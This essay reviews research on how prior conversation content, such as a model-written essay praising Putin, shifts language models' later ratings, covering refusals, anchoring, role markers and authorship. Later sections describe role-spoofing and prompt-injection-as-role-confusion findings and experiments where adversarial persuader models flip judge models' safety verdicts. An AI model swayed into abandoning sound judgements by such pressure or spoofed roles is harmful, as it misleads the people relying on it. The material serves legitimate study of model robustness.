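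There is less evidence on wording, at least for political leaders. Wang and Koch reworded each of a sample of their moral dilemmas in two ways. Depending on the model, the most likely answer stayed the same across all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas. Each model's ranking of the dilemmas was much more stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.87. Wording can also change what the question is about. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to "estimate" Putin's qualities from its broad knowledge, which a model could take as a request for the expert consensus, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked whether the model approved of him.

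The Putin study contains some evidence on how prompt wording and model version affect ratings. After writing an essay on the normal distribution, GPT-4o rated Putin's vision at about 5.8 in an early pilot and 5.05 in Study 1. That drop of about 0.8 is slightly larger than the gap between ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays on the same question. Either the reworded instructions or OpenAI's update could be responsible. The control prompt that nominally offered a choice was the same in Study 1 and Study 2, but the rating of Putin's economic policies after that prompt fell from 4.67 to 4.35. The two studies were at most a few weeks apart.

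Updates can matter this much because companies can redo post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, while keeping the product's name. *It's the humans, not the data* traces models' preferences between countries mainly to this stage.

This doesn't undermine the essay effect, since Lehr and colleagues compared conversations that used the same model, language and questions. But the effect is less surprising if translating a question can move some models' ratings by half a point or more. GPT-4o's rating of Putin may never have been very stable, in which case a shift after 600 words of praise is not remarkable. The control rating of 3.9 for Putin's leadership also deserves less weight, because it describes only GPT-4o's answers to one English question in October 2024.

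### Refusals

Some conversations produce no rating, and a researcher who leaves them out assumes that the missing ratings would have resembled the others. Suppose a model would give a leader a 3 in half of its conversations and a 5 in the rest, but refuses to answer in most of those where it would give a 3. Its average without refusals would be 4, but the recorded ratings average more than 4. If refusals are also more common after one kind of essay than another, they can create or hide a difference in average rating between the essay groups.

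That condition held in the API pilot of the Putin study, where refusals also depended on the instructions for the neutral essay. GPT-4o left at least one question unanswered in all 20 conversations when it was ordered to write the essay, and in 12 of 20 when it nominally had a choice. Lehr and colleagues were right to treat those control ratings as useless. On the website, where refusals were rare, any distortion was probably small.

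Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted any response that wasn't in the required format as a refusal and left it out of the average. Refusals were generally uncommon and no more frequent for authoritarian leaders than for democratic ones, but the researchers warn against reading much into the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta, which refused often. They also had another model read a sample of the explanations that came with valid answers, to check whether the original model had taken a position or had hedged and picked a number because the format required one.

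Missing answers can also distort comparisons between languages. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), between 0.3% and 1.8% of answers in English were unusable, but the rates in Persian were high for every model. An apparent difference between the opinions a model gives in English and Persian might partly reflect which questions got usable answers in each language.

Reading probabilities does not solve the problem of refusals, and can make them harder to notice. Wang and Koch's formula divides each digit's probability by the total for all seven digits. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "I", as the first word of "I can't rate political leaders", the formula still produces a complete set of ratings from the remaining 0.1. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the digits' total probability before the division.

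### Whether a rating predicts anything else

If a rating reflects something general about how a model treats a leader, it should help predict what the model does in other tasks. Models tend to show similar leanings when the other task also calls for a judgement. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asks models to score identical policies while changing which government endorses them. GPT-5's average approval score was 80.5 when the United States endorsed the policy and 63.2 when Russia did. DeepSeek's scores differed much less, at 85.2 for the United States and 81.0 for Russia. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), GPT-5.6 supported 4% of social media posts from Russia's ruling party and opposed 17%. It supported 42% of posts from the Russian opposition and opposed 2%. It took neither side on most posts in both groups.

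The person named in a text can affect a model's rating even when the task does not ask for an opinion. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) has models judge whether a sentence is positive or negative about the person it names. Their classifications were more negative than usual for Adolf Hitler (−0.81) and Donald Trump (−0.23), and more positive for Kennedy (+0.13). Lehr and colleagues had a similar problem when they used Claude 3.5 to judge how persuasive GPT-4o's essays about Putin were. Claude consistently would not call the favourable essays persuasive, and seemed to give them lower marks the more they praised him. The researchers assumed that Claude disagreed with the essays, and instead asked it how satisfying each would be to a reader who shared the writer's view.

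The link is weaker when the tasks differ more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked their models to name role models for 222 nationalities. In English, the same models that rated democratic leaders higher often named authoritarian figures, who made up about 36% of the politicians they suggested. These results may not contradict each other, because the models seemed to treat "role model" as meaning something like "important historical figure". They named fewer authoritarians, but still some, when the researchers specified that a role model should be a good example to others.

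*AuAu* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It measures how often models give authoritarian responses to a multiple-choice questionnaire, the same kind of questionnaire with open answers, behavioural tasks and realistic requests. On questions about authoritarian aggression, the rates for DeepSeek V3.2 were 21%, 0%, 48% and 1% respectively. For EuroLLM, a smaller European model, they were 47%, 14%, 50% and 0%. EuroLLM's rate was more than twice DeepSeek's on the multiple-choice questionnaire, but the two models differed by at most two percentage points on the behavioural tasks and realistic requests.

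The multiple-choice format is the one closest to a rating from 1 to 7. A model's rating of Putin is therefore some guide to how it will judge a policy or a post connected with him, but a poor guide to what it will do when nobody asks for a judgement. All of this evidence also concerns ratings given without an essay. Lehr and colleagues measured only ratings, so their data cannot show whether writing in praise of Putin would change how GPT-4o summarised a news report about him later in the same conversation, for example.

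## How earlier text in a conversation changes a later rating

An essay could change GPT-4o's rating of Putin even if GPT-4o has no mechanism for keeping its answers consistent. The probability of each rating depends on all the text in the context window, so adding 600 words of praise would very likely change the probabilities.

### From the essay to the rating

Suppose a model has just written an essay praising a leader, and the user asks for a rating with a short explanation. The model is probably more likely to mention a fact from the essay, such as that wages rose during the leader's first term, than one it would have to recall from training. The essay also makes words like "stability" and "decisive" more likely, because texts tend to repeat their own vocabulary. Once the explanation contains a few favourable points, a rating of 5 fits it better than a 2, because reasons and verdicts usually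 agree in the text the model was trained on. If the model gives the number first, the essay directly affects the probability of each digit.

In an invented example, a model that has not yet written an essay rates a leader 2, 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so its average rating is 2.75. Suppose writing a favourable essay multiplies the odds of each rating against the rating one point below it by exp(0.8), or about 2.2. To find the new probabilities, we multiply each old one by exp(0.8 × rating), then divide by the sum of these products, 12.19, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

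| Rating | Probability before | exp(0.8 × rating) | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.95 | 2.48 | 0.203 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 11.02 | 3.31 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 24.53 | 3.68 | 0.302 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 54.60 | 2.73 | 0.224 |

The average rating is now about 3.55, and the most likely rating has risen from 2 to 4, even though nothing in the calculation represents a wish to be consistent.

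In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found that mentioning an earlier score in the prompt can change a model's rating. They had eight models grade texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note giving a supposed score from an earlier attempt, which the researchers had picked at random from the range below 4. On one piece of creative writing, which they chose because it showed a strong effect, GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 a probability of 0.93 without the note. With the note, almost all the probability moved to 4. Across 20 texts, the note lowered the average score in seven of the eight models, by 0.03 to 0.7 points.

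The same reweighting changes the average rating much less when the model is nearly certain. If a model gives a rating of 3 a probability of 0.98, and ratings of 2 and 4 a probability of 0.01 each, the factor of 2.2 raises its average rating by only 0.02.

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin were fairly concentrated, though it was not nearly certain of any one rating. The effect sizes in Study 1 imply that its leadership ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.44 among conversations with the same kind of essay, or a variance of about 0.19. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, multiplying each rating's probability by exp(*t* × rating) raises the average by *t* times the variance. To produce the observed rise of 0.8 points, *t* has to be about 4.2. The favourable essay would therefore have to multiply the probability of each rating, relative to the rating one point below, by more than 60, compared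 with 2.2 in the invented example.

A long text might well have that much influence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the text in the window as evidence about which of two "concepts" applies, such as whether the model is playing a narcissist. Writing *c* for the concept, *c*′ for its absence and *x* for the text,

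log [*P*(*c* | *x*) / *P*(*c*′ | *x*)] = log [*P*(*c*) / *P*(*c*′)] + log [*P*(*x* | *c*) / *P*(*x* | *c*′)]

The first term on the right is the model's starting point, and the second is what the text adds. Contributions add up, so many weak hints can produce a large change. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, then asked whether a new statement was something it would say. As examples were added, its answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. A model built on this equation very closely predicted data not used to fit it (*r* = 0.98). However, a series of short answers differs from an essay, and the other two models they tested were also small.

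The last term in the equation should be close to zero, because an essay written on request is weak evidence of its writer's opinion. A writer who admired Putin and one who despised him would both have produced it. The rating still changes, perhaps because the essay makes favourable facts more available, without being treated as a sign of opinion. Or perhaps GPT-4o doesn't fully allow for the fact that someone asked for the essay.

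A text's effect on a model seems to depend partly on how the text is presented. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3. They then gave the model a conversation in which an AI discussed its own consciousness. For questions on that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the classifier then reversed the true and false answers, while its results for basic science facts stayed roughly the same. A clearly labelled science fiction story had a much weaker effect. An essay requested as a one-sided argument probably falls between a sincere conversation and a labelled story.

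In a broad sense, conditional generation explains everything a chat model writes. If GPT-4o had learned a strong tendency to agree with its own past statements, that tendency would also change the probabilities of the next token. Conditional generation competes with Lehr and colleagues' explanation only if it means that the essay's content changes the rating regardless of who wrote the essay or why.

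### Telling the model to ignore the essay

Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o to base its ratings on its broad knowledge and not on the earlier task, but the essay remained part of the computation that produced the ratings. A model computes an internal representation of each token it reads, and later tokens draw on those representations through a mechanism called attention. Because the instruction comes after the essay, it does not change the essay's representations. It can make the model draw on them less, but only by influencing later tokens through attention, as other text in the context window does.

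Ding (2026) shows in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* that text can still influence a model after being corrected. He gave nine models short passages that, for example, said a meeting was on Thursday and then corrected the day to Monday. In eight of the nine, the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" in a later sentence about the meeting were 1.8 to 10 times higher than in a control passage where Thursday was the day of a dinner. The models could still get the day right, since those odds might start out very low. In six models, the old information affected the answer through the text that followed it, including the correction itself. Ding concludes that adding a correction works less well than removing the text.

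*Lost with a Map* (2026) offers more direct evidence that models use earlier text as well as store it. When researchers stopped eight models from attending to the place in a dialogue where a relevant value first appeared, accuracy fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking other stretches of the same length made almost no difference.

How well an instruction to disregard something works seems to depend on the task. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that telling GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore an "expert" opinion in the prompt did not effectively reduce its influence. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried a firm warning with GPT-4.1, telling it that earlier scores must not influence its judgement. These are its average scores for one summary:

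| | No earlier score | With an earlier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| With warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning raised both averages by about a quarter of a point but did not reduce the effect of the note. Scores given with the note rose from 3.82 to 4.04, which would look like evidence that the warning worked if those scores were considered alone. Without the warning, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores when the earlier score was higher. The warning removed that relationship, but including the note still lowered the score.

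The same warning worked much better when GPT-4.1 had to sort marketing messages into three categories. A wrong label in the prompt lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was there, although GPT-4.1 still switched to the wrong label in 7 of the 163 cases it got right without that label. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews related studies with similarly mixed results. Instructions did not reliably help models auditing code recover from false assurances that the code was safe, but models grading answers often ignored a wrong reference answer.

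The instruction roughly halved the effect in the Putin pilots, which puts them in the middle. Every condition in the main studies had the instruction, including the control group, so it could not have produced a misleading comparison like the one in Kapetanovic and colleagues' table. But the essay effect that remained is not evidence that GPT-4o sincerely held a new opinion, because irrelevant scores can also influence a rating despite an equally clear instruction.

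To follow such an instruction perfectly, a model would have to work out what it would have said without the essay. Models may be unable to do this. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes a method for finding words that change a model's output when removed, even though the model judges that removing them would change nothing. A model that misjudges the essay's influence could correct too far. One of Ding's nine models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from the corrected value instead of towards it. So if an instruction brought the average essay effect to zero, the model might have ignored the essay, or it might have happened to compensate for it by about the right amount.

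### Debate, persuasion and reading

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (November 2025) is the broadest study of how a conversation changes a model's answers. Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models a question, had them do a task that filled the context window, and then asked the question again.

In some of these tasks, another model tried to change the first model's position. The researchers used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety requests on which two models disagreed. One dilemma was whether a city should let street artists perform with amplifiers when they lack some of the permits. For each safety request, one model had agreed to help the user and the other had refused. In the debates, each model argued for its own side. In the persuasion task, one model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds using a single technique, such as citing facts, appealing to moral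 values or telling stories that invite empathy.

In the other tasks, which involved no attempt at persuasion, models either read up to 80,000 words of a political text and summarised its spirit, or researched the text on the web. The 14 texts included Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and Karl Marx's *Capital*. Before and after these tasks, the models took sides on 51 political topics, such as gun control and rent control.

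The researchers measured actions as well as answers. They either asked a model what it would do as the official in charge or gave it software tools and a job to complete. In one job, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to admit or turn away travellers. GPT-5-mini then judged which side each action favoured. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of stated answers that changed sides, and the second is the percentage of actions that did.

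| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
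| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5 changed sides in 72.7% of cases when another model used facts to persuade it, the highest figure in the table. The researchers chose questions on which capable models disagree, so GPT-5 was probably less settled on them than on most questions. Half were safety requests, where a model that refuses can persuade its partner by pointing out a possible harm, and Geng and colleagues report that Claude 4 Sonnet's refusals often had this effect. When GPT-5 rated its agreement from 0 to 100 instead of picking a side, its average answer moved by 29.4 points, still a large shift, equivalent to about 1.8 points on a seven-point scale.

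The choice of technique mattered less than the choice of model. GPT-5 changed sides in 61% to 73% of cases depending on the technique, and Claude 4 Sonnet in 15% to 29%. GPT-5 changed sides in more than half of the debates even though its own arguments for its first answer were in the context window, so the other model's arguments often outweighed its own.

Reading a political text changed the models' answers less than persuasion did, and mostly moved them towards the text's politics. Conservative texts had the larger effect. Grok 4 changed sides on 51% of topics after reading *Conservatism*, but on 16% after reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The models' first answers leaned progressive, so they had more room to move in a conservative direction. The ratings of Putin followed a similar pattern on some questions.

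Some of these changes may be ordinary variation. The study does not appear to include a control in which a model answered the same question twice with nothing relevant in between. The research task gives a rough idea of what such a control might show for the political questions. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so asking again seems to have little effect on it. For most of the other models, the figure was around 10%, not far below some of their results for reading.

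Grok 4's results also seem to contain some noise. After each of the seven progressive texts, it changed sides on 14% to 28% of topics, but its average agreement moved by at most about one point on the 100-point scale. Real changes of position should have moved the ratings more. After *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme, it changed sides on 51% of topics and its agreement moved by 56 points on average. The effect of the conservative texts on Grok 4 is therefore hard to dismiss as noise.

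Longer contexts did not always produce larger shifts. During persuasion, the models' stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew. The shift kept increasing as the models read 5,000, 20,000 and then 80,000 tokens of conservative text, but with progressive text it came early or not at all. A 600-word essay is much shorter than these texts, but the results suggest that a short text can be enough to cause a shift.

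Geng and colleagues also tested whether particular facts and arguments caused the shift. They blanked out the sentences most closely related to each political topic. Even with 200 sentences missing, Grok 4 changed sides about as often as before after reading conservative texts. Putting only those sentences in the context window did not consistently reproduce the original shift. The general outlook of a text may therefore matter more than what it says about the topic. The test covered only two models and ten topics, and its results don't apply directly to an essay in which nearly every sentence is about Putin. Still, they are evidence against the idea that an essay changes a rating only by supplying favourable facts.

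Actions also changed, but not at the same rate as answers. Under persuasion, GPT-5's answers changed more often than its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet's actions changed more often than its answers. Geng and colleagues suggest that actions also depend on the demands of the task and on safety training. The difference may also come from how actions were measured. In the border job, GPT-5-mini classified turning away a traveller without documents as support for stricter immigration controls, but a model might do that simply because the rules require it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions changed about as often after research as after reading, which again suggests a high level of background variation. Conversations can evidently change what models do, but the size of a change in ratings doesn't reliably indicate how much behaviour changes, if at all.

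### How long the shift lasts

Nobody seems to have measured how long the essay effect lasts. Lehr and colleagues asked for the rating straight after the essay, with only a thank-you in between. Geng and colleagues also measured shifts immediately and list persistence and decay as questions for future work.

The passage of time should not change the rating by itself. If a user returns to a chat after a month, the software sends the model the same text, including the whole essay, whereas a person would have forgotten much of it by then. Unless the company has updated the model, the rating comes from the same distribution as before.

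In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, text that is equally likely whatever the model thinks of the leader adds log 1, which is zero, so half an hour of help with a spreadsheet after the essay would not change the essay's effect on the rating. Real models may draw less on text that is further back, in which case the effect would fade as the conversation grew. An experimenter could test this by inserting different amounts of neutral text between the essay and the question.

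A user who wants a fairer rating might do better to ask for the opposing case than to tell the model to forget the first essay. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) suggests countering a misleading number with more balanced information, and *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* recommends collecting hints from several angles. When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma 3 a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, its internal representations swung back and forth. The two essays may not cancel out, however, and the more recent one may have more influence on the rating.

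Deleting the essay is more reliable, provided that nothing written since depends on it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions living in Paris. One reply uses that information and a later reply draws on the first, so the information remains after the user's message is gone. Similarly, if a model wrote an essay and then rated the leader a 5, deleting only the essay would leave a rating that reflects it. Kapetanovic and colleagues' results suggest that this old rating could influence a new one. Lehr and colleagues avoided this problem by returning the conversation to the end of the essay before each new question. The problem is more likely in long chats, because software that drops the oldest messages to save space may keep replies based on them.

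A new conversation removes the essay and everything that followed from it, so the rating should return to its usual distribution unless a memory feature brings something back. That could be as little as a note that the user once wanted an essay praising Putin. Because such a note contains more information about the user than about Putin, any effect on the rating might come from the model trying to please the user. Lehr and colleagues ran their main studies with memory switched off, so there is no good evidence on whether the essay effect can carry over this way.

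## Whether it matters that the model wrote the essay

GPT-4o rated Putin higher after writing an essay in his favour, but it might have done the same after reading praise that someone else had written. Lehr and colleagues could not rule this out, because GPT-4o wrote every essay in their studies. Cummins and colleagues tested it in a critique published in PNAS in August 2025, by sometimes giving the model a finished essay.

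### Three experiments with a supplied essay

Cummins and colleagues reused the prompts from Study 1 but varied who provided the essay. The model wrote it in half of the conditions, as in Study 1, and the user's message included it in the other half. Each essay argued either for or against Putin, so every experiment had four conditions.

They ran one experiment through the chat website and another through the API. For the third, they put the whole exchange, including the essay, into a single block of text, with tags that attributed it to the model or to the user.

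In all three experiments, ratings were higher after favourable essays than after unfavourable ones, whoever provided the essay. Cummins and colleagues call the model ChatGPT-4o in the abstract of their preprint.

The letter mentions no neutral essay, so its experiments show the gap between ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays, but not how far each kind of essay moved the rating from a neutral baseline. Leaving out the neutral essay did have one advantage for the work done through the API, where GPT-4o had often refused to rate Putin after writing a neutral essay about the normal distribution.

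The single-block experiment tests something slightly different from the other two because it varies only *attributed authorship*, meaning whom the conversation presents as the essay's source. The researchers supplied all of the text in both conditions and changed only the tags. On the chat website, *actual authorship*, meaning whether the model generated the essay, changed too.

### Two arguments in one letter

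Lehr and colleagues treated a "context window effect" as a rival to their own explanation, and argued that it could not account for the effect of offering a choice. Cummins and colleagues object, without relying on an experiment, that the context window is "a fact, not a rival hypothesis". The words "freely choose" are in the window too, so the choice effect is also an effect of context. They see talk of an analogue of selfhood as an attempt to explain, at a different level, why a particular piece of context has its effect.

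Cummins and colleagues are right about this, and Lehr and colleagues framed the alternatives badly. But the point does not count against an analogue of selfhood, which would also have to work through the context window. Cummins and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion than in their title. They write that the evidence "does not favor any phenomenological interpretation over another", so one of those interpretations could still be correct.

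The critics also argue that the burden of proof is on Lehr and colleagues, who gave no evidence that their effects differ in kind from a model's general sensitivity to prompts. Small changes in the format or wording of a prompt can alter a model's output dramatically, often in ways that no person would expect. This objection is weak against the essay effect. Arbitrary sensitivity to format should push ratings up in some experiments and down in others, but the ratings moved towards the essay in all 12 of the original pilots and in all three of the critics' experiments. The objection is stronger against the choice effect, which depends on a few words in the prompt.

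The other argument is empirical. GPT-4o can adjust its opinion to fit what it has done only if it in some sense distinguishes its own text from the user's. Cummins and colleagues write that it does not make this distinction, because all text enters the context window regardless of who wrote it. They offer the three experiments as an illustration.

### Comparing the sizes of the shifts

The experiments show that GPT-4o's rating can shift even when the model is given an essay instead of writing one. Dissonance theory does not explain this shift, because reading an essay is not an act that contradicts one's opinion. Some other process must therefore be able to change the rating.

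That process may not be the only one involved. Janis and King could detect the effect of improvising a speech only because they compared how much speakers and listeners changed their opinions, not just whether they did.

To find out what authorship adds, we have to subtract one gap from the other:

authorship effect = (gap after the model's own essays) − (gap after supplied essays)

Each gap is the average rating after favourable essays minus the average after unfavourable ones. Suppose the results looked like this (the numbers are invented):

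| Who provided the essay | Rating after favourable essay | Rating after unfavourable essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| User | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The ratings follow the essay in both rows. With 50 conversations per condition, both gaps would be statistically significant, but the authorship effect is 0.5 points, a third of the gap after the model's own essays.

Cummins and colleagues present their results as a bar chart with 95% confidence intervals, but the text of their letter gives no averages and no test of the difference between the two gaps. They write that the shift occurred "independent of its author", which could mean that it appeared whoever wrote the essay or that it was equally large in both cases. Only an equally large shift would show that authorship adds nothing. Their data are public, so other researchers can calculate the difference.

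A small authorship effect would be hard to detect because its estimate combines four averages. If the ratings vary as much as the leadership ratings in Study 1 (a standard deviation of about 0.44), the estimate's standard error with *n* conversations per condition is 2 × 0.44 / √*n*. With 50 conversations per condition, that is about 0.12, and the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 points, nearly a quarter of the 1.5-point gap that Lehr and colleagues found. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 points would require about 270 conversations per condition.

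Even two equal gaps would not quite rule out an effect of authorship, because supplying an essay changes more than who wrote it. A user who supplies a page of praise for Putin may appear to agree with it more than a user who asks for one to be written. If the model adjusts its rating to suit the user, the shift after supplied essays could grow and hide a real effect of authorship. The Study 1 prompt also told GPT-4o that it could choose which essay to write, which makes little sense when the essay is already supplied.

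### The reply

In the abstract of their reply, Lehr and colleagues report "new data that invalidate CEH's evidentiary claim" (CEH are the critics' initials). The abstract includes no design or figures, and at least three different results could fit that description.

If GPT-4o's ratings moved further after its own essays than after supplied ones, the claim that authorship is irrelevant would be wrong, but supplied essays would still have an effect. If offering a choice increased the shift only when GPT-4o wrote the essay, the case for an analogue of selfhood would be stronger, because the essay's content could not explain that pattern. If ratings did not move at all after supplied essays, the new data would contradict three experiments. That result seems unlikely, because other kinds of text readily change a model's answers.

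The abstract is therefore a reason to be cautious about the claim that writing the essay has no added effect, but it is not enough to overturn the finding that a supplied essay can shift the rating.

### How authorship could make a difference

For a model like GPT-4o, the act of generating an essay cannot matter by itself. Suppose a researcher copies an essay that GPT-4o wrote in one conversation and places it in a second conversation, in the same position and with the same text around it. The model now has exactly the same input as if it had just written the essay, so the probability of each rating is the same too, apart from tiny numerical differences in the computation. (A model that keeps its written reasoning in the context window is different, because the copy would lack the reasoning.)

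Authorship can still affect the rating by changing which essay appears, or by changing how the conversation presents it. We can write the average rating as

*R*(*s*, *r*) = Σₑ *P*(*e* | *s*) × *E*(rating | *e*, *r*)

Here *s* is the writer of the essay, *e* is a particular essay, and *r* is the role the conversation attributes the essay to, such as the model or the user. *P*(*e* | *s*) is the probability that the writer produces this essay, and *E* is the average rating the model gives after reading it in that role. Changing the writer alters only *P*, while changing the role alters only *E*.

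For example, suppose GPT-4o gives an average rating of 5.0 after a favourable essay about economic growth and 4.4 after one about military strength. If GPT-4o writes about growth 80% of the time, its average rating is 4.88. If a human writer chooses each subject half the time, the average is 4.70. Authorship then changes the average by 0.18 points through the choice of subject, even though the model has no information about who wrote each essay.

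An experimenter could separate the two influences by taking essays from GPT-4o and essays of the same length and slant from another writer, then presenting each one to the model once as its own earlier reply and once as part of a user's message. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied the origin and presentation of a piece of work in much this way. They found that models were most lenient toward work they had actually just produced, though the models were rating the work itself rather than its subject.

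### Role markers

Chat software marks each message with special tokens that show whether it came from the user, the model, or the developer's standing instructions (the *system* message). These tokens differ between model families (*The Self-Correction Illusion*, 2026). A model might also infer the author from a message's content and style. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) treats the tokens and this inference as two separate, imperfect ways for a model to track who is speaking.

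The markers are also part of the context window, so a model may be able to tell its own text from the user's even though all text ends up there. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They presented each of 150 short texts as the model's own message, as a user's message and as a system message, changing only the markers. They did this with 25 models whose internal activity researchers can inspect.

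In 13 of the 25 models, the internal representation of the message marked as the model's own differed more from the representations of the other two versions than those differed from each other. Seven of these 13 models could also recognise their own messages when asked. For example, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 when the markers presented the message as its own, and at most 0.07 when they did not. None of the 12 models without the internal difference recognised their own messages.

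The difference also affected what the models predicted next when nobody asked about authorship. Li and colleagues measured how much the predictions changed when a message moved out of the model's own role, and divided this by how much they changed when it moved between the user and system roles. The median ratio was 5.1 in the seven models that recognised their own messages, 1.3 in the six that had the internal difference but could not recognise their messages, and 0.46 in the remaining 12.

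To check that the internal difference caused the models' answers, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. When they replaced the relevant part of the model's internal state with the values from the user version of the same text, the rate of "you" answers fell to 0.07 or less in every case. They also had models play a guessing game in which a message announced that its writer had set the secret number. A model should wait for a guess if it wrote the message, and make a guess if the user did. In the models that could play the game properly, the same kind of edit could change whether they waited or guessed.

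About half of the models that Li and colleagues tested meaningfully distinguish their own text from the user's, so Cummins and colleagues were too quick to say that a model does not. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so whether it makes this distinction is unknown. Larger models were only somewhat more likely to have the internal difference and to recognise their own messages, and several models with around 30 billion parameters showed neither.

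A model that can distinguish the two may still not rate a leader differently because of it. The models' answers to simple arithmetic questions stayed at least 93% correct whatever the role or edit. But arithmetic has right answers, and a model's rating of a politician is much less fixed. Li and colleagues did not ask for such ratings. Their texts also did not have to come from the model being tested, so their results concern attributed authorship, as do experiments that simply tell a model a view is its own.

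### The model's own style and arguments

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that a model tends to represent text that sounds like an assistant as the assistant's own, even when the markers around it assign it to another role. This does not conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, who used the same text in every role and so did not test whether style can outweigh the markers.

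The critique is harder to assess if the essays that Cummins and colleagues supplied came from GPT-4o or a similar model, because GPT-4o may have treated them partly as its own even though they appeared in the user's message. Two equal shifts would then be weak evidence about whether perceived authorship matters. Essays by human writers would give a clearer contrast, but the researchers would have to match their slant to that of GPT-4o's essays. GPT-4o's favourable essays were extremely favourable, and a more balanced human essay might shift the rating less for that reason alone.

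A model's own essay also contains the arguments that the model tends to pick, which could make the essay either more or less effective at changing its rating. GPT-4o tends to write points to which it assigns high probability, and it may also be most likely to repeat these points when it explains its rating. But an essay from someone else can contain facts or arguments that GPT-4o would never have produced, and these might move the rating further.

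### Whether a model is best at persuading itself

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, offers some evidence on whether a model's own arguments work especially well on it. Nine models acted as judges, deciding, for example, whether a reply was safe or whether a human had written a text. A persuader model then tried to change the judge's verdict over as many as ten turns, adapting to the judge's replies. Three models served as persuaders, and each also faced a copy of itself as the judge.

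The judge received the persuader's arguments marked as ordinary user messages, with no sign that a model had written them. So if a model is better at persuading its copy than at persuading others, the advantage must come from the content and wording of its arguments.

The table's first column of figures shows how often each persuader changed the judge's verdict. On five-point scales, a change means a move of at least two points. The other column shows how often the same judges changed their verdicts on average across all six kinds of pressure in the study, from a simple "are you sure?" to the adaptive persuader. These averages are calculated from the study's figures for how often each judge kept its verdict.

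| Persuader and judge | Changed by this persuader | Changed on average, all pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus against itself | 70% | 49% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus against another Claude model | 62% | 49% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus against other companies' models | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 against itself | 69% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 against other GPT models | 72% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 against other companies' models | 62% | 32% |
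| Grok-4.1 Reasoning against itself | 19% | 19% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning against another Grok model | 55% | 35% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning against other companies' models | 36% | 38% |

The figures in the first column compare one persuader across different judges, so they partly reflect how easily each judge can be swayed by any persuader. Claude is its own most effective persuader in that column, but it also changed its verdict more often than most of the other judges under pressure of all kinds. GPT-5.4 does about as well against itself as against related models. Grok is remarkably bad at persuading itself, but Grok-4.1 Reasoning was the hardest of the nine judges to sway and resisted its own copy about as well as it resisted everything else.

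A judge's general readiness to change its mind therefore explains much of the pattern. Claude's success rate was 23 points higher against itself than against other companies' models, but Claude was also 17 points more likely than those models to change its verdict under pressure in general. (The two columns overlap a little, because adaptive persuasion is one of the six kinds of pressure.)

The same problem appears in the results for individual tasks. Claude's largest advantage came when the judges had to decide whether a political answer was hedged. It persuaded its copy 99.5% of the time and the other judges 42.6%. On that task, however, Claude gave up its verdict about 82% of the time on average across all pressures, and the others 36%.

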